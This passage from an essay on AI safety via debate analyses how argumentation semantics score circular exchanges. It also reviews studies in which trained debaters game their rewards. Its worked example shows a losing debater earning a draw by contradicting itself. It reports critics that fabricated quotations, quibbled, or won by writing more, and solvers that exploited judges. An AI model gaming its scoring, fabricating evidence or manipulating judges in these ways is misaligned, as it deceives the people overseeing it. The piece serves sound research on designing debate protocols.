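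Mistakes about which statements make the same claim can also add or remove cycles. ArgRE first finds requirements with similar wording, and a model then classifies them as redundant or conflicting. Two requirements that limit the same process to 500 and 30 milliseconds may be worded almost identically. If the model classifies them as redundant, the system may merge them and remove the conflict. A program that merges two arguments after drawing an attack between them turns that attack into a self-attack. A mutual attack becomes a chain if the program gives a repeated claim a second node.

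## How should a circular exchange between two AI debaters be scored?

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate in front of a human judge, a method known as AI safety via debate. The judge picks a winner, and training makes each system more likely to argue in ways that win. They hoped that true claims would be easier to defend than false ones against a capable opponent looking for flaws. If so, a judge could supervise answers too hard for them to check alone.

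In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) define a debate protocol as the rules of the debate and the rewards. Whatever one debater gains, the other loses. The protocol works if optimal play leads to correct answers to almost all questions. The scoring rule therefore affects what debaters learn to say. If some move turns a loss into a draw, losing debaters will learn to make it during training.

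Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) show how strong this effect can be in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a language model both to solve maths problems and to criticise its own solutions, with a weaker model as judge. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. They instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. It often conceded early in training, but later it rarely did, and it also quibbled about the wording of problems. A prompt that only asked for the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour. Telling debaters not to contradict themselves will probably not help much either if the scoring rewards contradictions.

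### A contradiction that earns a draw

Suppose two AI debaters, A and B, argue about a software patch:

1. A claims that the patch is safe (p).
2. B objects that the crash log shows the new build failing, and that it shows the server clock in order (q).
3. A answers that the log's time stamp predates the new build (r).
4. B replies that the clock was wrong that day (u).

After three turns, r attacks q and q attacks p. Nothing attacks r, so we accept r and p, and A wins. B's last reply, u, attacks r because a time stamp from a faulty clock proves little. But q cites evidence that the clock was working, so it also attacks u. Now u attacks r, r attacks q, and q attacks u, which gives the three-cycle with a target, with r, q, u and p in place of Anna's, Ben's, Carla's and Dan's testimonies.

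Grounded and preferred semantics now leave everything undecided. If the judge scores this as a draw, B has gained a draw by contradicting itself.

Stage semantics and CF2 give the extensions {r, p}, {q} and {u, p}. A's claim, p, is in two of the three, so it is credulously but not sceptically accepted, and a judge who requires sceptical acceptance would not give A the win. Under weak admissibility, the only weakly preferred extension is {p}, so A wins. A also wins under tenability, because B has used q against the patch and so can't consistently use u to defend q. This reason fits the case better than the one from weak admissibility.

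B's last reply also moves the numerical scores in B's favour. Under the h-categoriser, it lowers p's score from 0.667 to 0.618 and raises q's from 0.5 to 0.618.

The verdict depends on the direction of one arrow. B's last reply also denies part of what q says, so we could draw that conflict as mutual. Then u defends both itself and p against q, and the only preferred extension is {u, p}. A wins because B's reply has refuted B's own objection. (The grounded extension is still empty.)

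### Repetition is a different problem

An exchange can also be circular because a debater repeats a claim. If B had answered r by repeating that the log shows the new build failing, the graph would not change and A would still win. Repetition would help B only if a program gave the repeated claim a new node and drew no attack on it. B's actual reply is a new claim, so a check for repetition would not detect it.

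In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) measured how far later turns return to earlier arguments. Four language models debated 71 motions in six languages, with eight turns per debate. For each argument, Lai found the most similar earlier one in the same debate. Similarity rose as the debates went on and there were more earlier arguments to match, and it was higher in Chinese than in English. Lai notes that the measure does not distinguish restating an argument from refining or rebutting it. A rebuttal often uses much the same words as the claim it denies.

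An instruction to add at least one new argument, example or trade-off in each turn lowered the similarity in all the languages. But "the clock was wrong that day" would satisfy that instruction, so asking for novelty doesn't discourage this kind of cycle.

Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Decoupling Thought from Speech*, simulated 270 three-agent crisis debates. They report that ordinary agents gradually fell into repetitive loops, while agents that first planned privately using retrieved documents stayed on course. However, their main index of degradation is uncalibrated, and the planning agents started with higher values on it. The index also doesn't measure which arguments attack which.

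### An odd cycle needs a debater who attacks itself

If each argument belongs to exactly one of two debaters, every odd cycle contains at least one attack between arguments of the same debater. This follows from a simple parity argument and is not a published result about debate. If every attack joined arguments of different debaters, the owner would change with each attack, as the labels do in a stable extension. After an odd number of attacks, we would be back at the first argument, which would then have to belong to the other debater.

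In the patch debate, this attack runs from q to u. Even cycles can occur without such an attack, and in a mutual rebuttal, for example, both debaters can be consistent. An odd cycle in a two-sided debate is therefore a warning that a debater's arguments conflict or that the graph is wrong.

Debaters sometimes argue in the alternative, so the conflict may not be a contradiction. A might say that the log predates the new build, and that even if it does not, a faulty disk caused the crash. A is not claiming that the new build crashed. If a program drops the "even if", it will record a conflict with r that A never created. Someone has to read the two statements before penalising anyone.

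Arguing in the alternative would not help B. If the clock was right, r refutes the crash claim, and if it was wrong, B must withdraw its claim that the clock was in order.

A claim can belong to both debaters if one concedes it to the other. If A conceded that the clock was wrong, u would also be A's claim and would conflict with A's own argument r. The parity argument still holds, because we find a conflict whichever debater we assign u to. But someone who concedes a claim has normally given up whatever it contradicts, so we should treat r as withdrawn. The judge should compare only the claims each debater still maintains.

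The argument fails with three debaters, because Anna, Ben and Carla can accuse one another in a ring without any of them being inconsistent. Three debaters are enough for any odd cycle longer than one attack, since two can alternate around the cycle and the third can take the remaining argument. In Masłowski and Chudziak's simulations, three agents defend mutually exclusive policies, so an odd cycle there would not be evidence of bad faith. If several debaters form two teams, the argument applies to the teams.

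### Draws and split rewards

Scoring an undecided debate as a draw is reasonable when both sides have a defensible position, but in the patch debate it gives B, which was about to lose, an incentive to contradict itself. If a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, the contradiction raises B's score from 0 to ½.

Scoring caught contradictions as losses does not remove this incentive. If a check catches them with probability c, B can expect (1 − c)/2 from contradicting itself, which is better than a certain loss unless the check never fails. The penalty has to be worse than an ordinary loss. If a caught contradiction scores −f, B does better by accepting the loss once f is greater than (1 − c)/(2c), which is 0.125 for a check that catches 80% of contradictions and 2 for one that catches 20%. Such penalties are technically easy to add. Kenton and colleagues already subtract points for overlong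 critiques and score responses in the wrong format as −1.

We could instead let one side win every undecided debate. If that side is B, B wins outright with its contradiction. If it is A, A gains from creating an odd cycle whenever it is losing. Suppose A has no answer to the crash log. A could say that nothing anyone says in this debate can be believed, a claim that attacks both itself and q. The patch's safety would then be undecided, and A would win.

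Brown-Cohen and colleagues do favour one side by default, but their debate has a different structure. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover must then show that one of these probabilities is wrong in a particular direction, and the estimator wins if neither side can find a flaw. This rule rejects correct arguments that depend on very exact probabilities, in order to avoid accepting false ones. The estimator only assigns probabilities, so it cannot make a reply like B's.

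Another option is to split the reward, giving A the fraction of extensions that contain p and B the rest. Under stage semantics and CF2, p is in two of three extensions, so A would get ⅔ and B ⅓. B still gains from the contradiction, and would gain more from a longer odd cycle. In a ring of five arguments with the same target, stage semantics gives five extensions, two of which contain the attacker of p, so B would get 2/5. As the odd ring grows, B's share approaches ½.

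Kenton and colleagues split the reward by votes, so six votes out of eight are worth 0.75. This is risky because it relies on the judges to notice the contradiction. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or fallacies. On average, the manipulative style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

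Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six language models, so typical rhetoric may have less effect than they found. They did not test self-contradiction. Their fallacies included begging the question, often called circular reasoning, but this means that an argument assumes its own conclusion, not that several arguments attack one another in a circle.

### Forbidding moves that close a cycle

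If the rules forbade any move that closes a cycle, B could not have made its last reply and A would have won. But it would also prevent legitimate ties. In the museum dispute, whoever spoke first would win, because the other side's contradictory evidence would close a cycle of two attacks.

Forbidding only odd cycles would allow ties, but it can punish the wrong debater. Suppose B contradicts itself in its first turn, saying both that the log shows the clock in order and that the clock was wrong that day. So far q attacks p and u, and there is no cycle. A then tries to reply that the time stamp predates the new build. This reply attacks q, and u attacks the reply, so it would complete an odd cycle and the rules forbid it. Nothing else attacks q, so B wins, and a debater could learn to contradict itself in this way on purpose.

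### Requiring consistent commitments

A better rule forbids the conflict itself, as tenability does. To say that the clock was wrong, B must first take back its claim that the clock was in order. Then q no longer attacks u, and the graph is a chain in which u attacks r, r attacks q, and q attacks p. B is now winning, and should be unless A can answer.

A can answer by citing evidence from the log that the clock was working (v), which attacks u. If B has no reply, A wins. If B's evidence about the clock also counts against v, then u and v attack each other and the debate is a genuine draw. The debaters are now arguing about the clock, which a judge may be able to check directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a debate about new code narrows to which version of a library the server runs. A person can check this without understanding the rest of the code.

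Once each debater is consistent, most of the disagreement between the rules disappears. Every attack then runs between A and B, and we can score p as follows:

1. List A's arguments. Cross out any argument with an attacker that no argument still on the list attacks, and repeat until nothing changes.
2. Do the same with B's arguments.
3. A wins if every attacker of p has been crossed out, and loses if p has been crossed out. Otherwise the debate is a draw.

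This works because the grounded extension attacks every argument we cross out. We cross out x only when it has an attacker y whose own attackers, if any, are already crossed out. The first such y has no attackers, so the grounded extension contains it. Arguments already shown to be in the grounded extension defend each later y, so the extension contains that y too. If we have crossed out all of p's attackers, the extension defends p and therefore contains it.

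If p and one of its attackers both survive, each belongs to an admissible set, because the arguments left on each list defend one another. Some preferred extensions then contain p, and others contain the attacker and so exclude p.

If a win requires sceptical acceptance, grounded and preferred semantics therefore agree on who wins. So do stable, semi-stable and stage semantics, which coincide with preferred semantics when a finite graph has no odd cycles. CF2 agrees as well, because every CF2 extension contains the grounded extension and every stable extension is a CF2 extension. A judge would not have to choose between these semantics.

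However, training debaters to be consistent might make them vague. Andrews and colleagues observe that the best policy in the strong version of their game is to play as little as possible, because every new commitment can lead to a contradiction. B, for example, would have been safer if it had never mentioned the clock.

Debaters might also learn to invent contradictions in their opponents' statements. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solver. A debater who accuses an opponent of inconsistency should therefore have to quote both statements, so that a program can check that they appear in the transcript.

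In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) required debaters to follow one coherent line of reasoning, mainly to stop truthful models from drifting towards the same position. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. This improvement does not show that consistency helped, because the single advocate in the comparison condition had to meet the same requirement. The requirement was also only an instruction, and models may stop following such instructions after training.

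### Letting a panel remove attacks

A panel of judges could also break the cycle. *Breaking the Cycle* (Müller, Istenič Urh and colleagues, 2024) studies a procedure in which each member ranks all the arguments that lie on cycles, and a voting rule combines the rankings into one. An attack between two arguments on the same cycle stays only if the attacker ranks higher. This removes every cycle, and the panel accepts the grounded extension of what remains.

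In the patch debate, only the top argument in the combined ranking matters:

- If r comes first, the panel accepts r, u and p, so A wins.
- If q comes first, it accepts q and r, so B wins.
- If u comes first, it accepts u and q, so B wins.

The contradiction gives B two arguments that could come first, while A has only one, so it can turn B's loss into a win, which is worse than a draw. The accepted arguments also always conflict. If u comes first, the panel accepts both that the log shows the clock in order and that the clock was wrong. Müller and colleagues note that removing attacks can cause such conflicts, though not when the cycles consist only of mutual attacks.

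The procedure helps self-attacking arguments even more. No argument ranks above itself, so the procedure deletes every self-attack. This leaves the remark that nothing said in the meeting can be believed with no attacker, so the panel accepts it and rejects Tom's estimate. Deleting self-attacking arguments beforehand would prevent this.

The choice of voting rule also causes trouble, because a panel that settles each conflict between arguments by majority vote can reject a claim that every judge accepts. Suppose B objects to A's main claim, and A has three answers to the objection. B has one further argument, y, and y and each of the answers contradict each other. Each of three judges finds a different answer more convincing than y, but finds y more convincing than the other two. Every judge therefore accepts one of A's answers, rejects the objection and accepts A's claim. But y beats each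 answer by two votes to one, so the panel rejects all three answers, accepts the objection and rejects A's claim.

Müller and colleagues prove that this problem is general. A Condorcet method is a voting rule that puts an option first whenever it beats every other option head-to-head. With at least four arguments on cycles and at least three judges, every such method can reject a unanimously accepted argument and accept a unanimously rejected one. The proof excludes the case of exactly four arguments and four judges, where at least one Condorcet method is safe. Rules that award points by position in a ranking also fail for some numbers of judges when there are four or more arguments.

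When at most three arguments lie on cycles, as in the patch debate, it is safe to rank them by first-place votes and break ties using one fixed judge's ranking. With any number of arguments, it is safe to adopt one judge's whole ranking, such as the ranking most judges submitted, but this also allows the same judge to decide every case.

Adding judges does not always improve verdicts either. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining judges significantly improved panels of language models. These panels voted on answers, and ranking arguments may be harder. If I had to use a panel in the patch debate, I would ask it whether q and u really conflict, and then make B choose between them.

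### The verdicts side by side

The table gives the verdicts on the four test graphs. The last column shows what happens to A's claim after B contradicts itself.

| Rule | 1. Mutual rebuttal | 2. Three-cycle with a target | 3. Self-attacker with a target | 4. Tie with an added self-attacker | Claim p in the patch debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, ideal | empty | empty | empty | empty | undecided |
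| Eager | empty | empty | empty | {b} | undecided |
| Preferred | {a} and {b} | only the empty set | only the empty set | {a} and {b} | undecided |
| Stable | {a} and {b} | none | none | {b} | no verdict |
| Semi-stable | {a} and {b} | only the empty set | only the empty set | {b} | undecided |
| Stage | {a} and {b} | {a, d}, {b} and {c, d} | {t} | {b} | in two of three extensions |
| CF2, stage2, SCF2 | {a} and {b} | {a, d}, {b} and {c, d} | {t} | {a} and {b} | in two of three extensions |
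| Cogency | {a} and {b} | only the empty set | {t} | {a} and {b} | undecided |
| Weak admissibility, tenability | {a} and {b} | {d} | {t} | {a} and {b} | accepted |
| h-categoriser | both 0.618 | all 0.618 | both 0.618 | a, b 0.618; s 0.477 | level with q |
| Removal of attacks by a panel | {a} or {b} | {a, c, d}, {a, b} or {b, c} | {s} | {a, s} or {b} | accepted only if r comes first |

Weak admissibility and tenability are the only rules in the table under which B gains nothing. They seemed too generous to Dan, but in the patch debate B is responsible for both q and u, so it is reasonable to hold the conflict between them against B, although the graph alone does not show this.

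### What has been tried in training?

Kenton and colleagues' results are encouraging for debate in general. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as training continued. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers raised it to 77.3%. But the researchers had to limit how much the critic could write, because in early runs without a limit it won almost every debate by writing more.

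In their debates, the solver spoke first, the critic spoke second, and in the longer version the solver then replied. The patch transcript needs four turns, so it could not have occurred in these debates. The critic spoke only once, so it could not contradict an earlier turn of its own. The judge also read the text directly, without an attack graph.

Kenton and colleagues allowed draws only in preliminary experiments, which did no better than training without a critic. They do not connect those draws with cycles, so the result is at most a weak reason to avoid draws in circular debates. Carro and colleagues and Liu and colleagues gave each side three turns, enough for B's move, but neither group trained the debaters.

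No one appears to have trained debaters under rules that forbid cycles, penalise inconsistent commitments or let a panel remove attacks. A first experiment could train debaters in four-turn debates under different scoring rules and count how often losing debaters start to contradict themselves.
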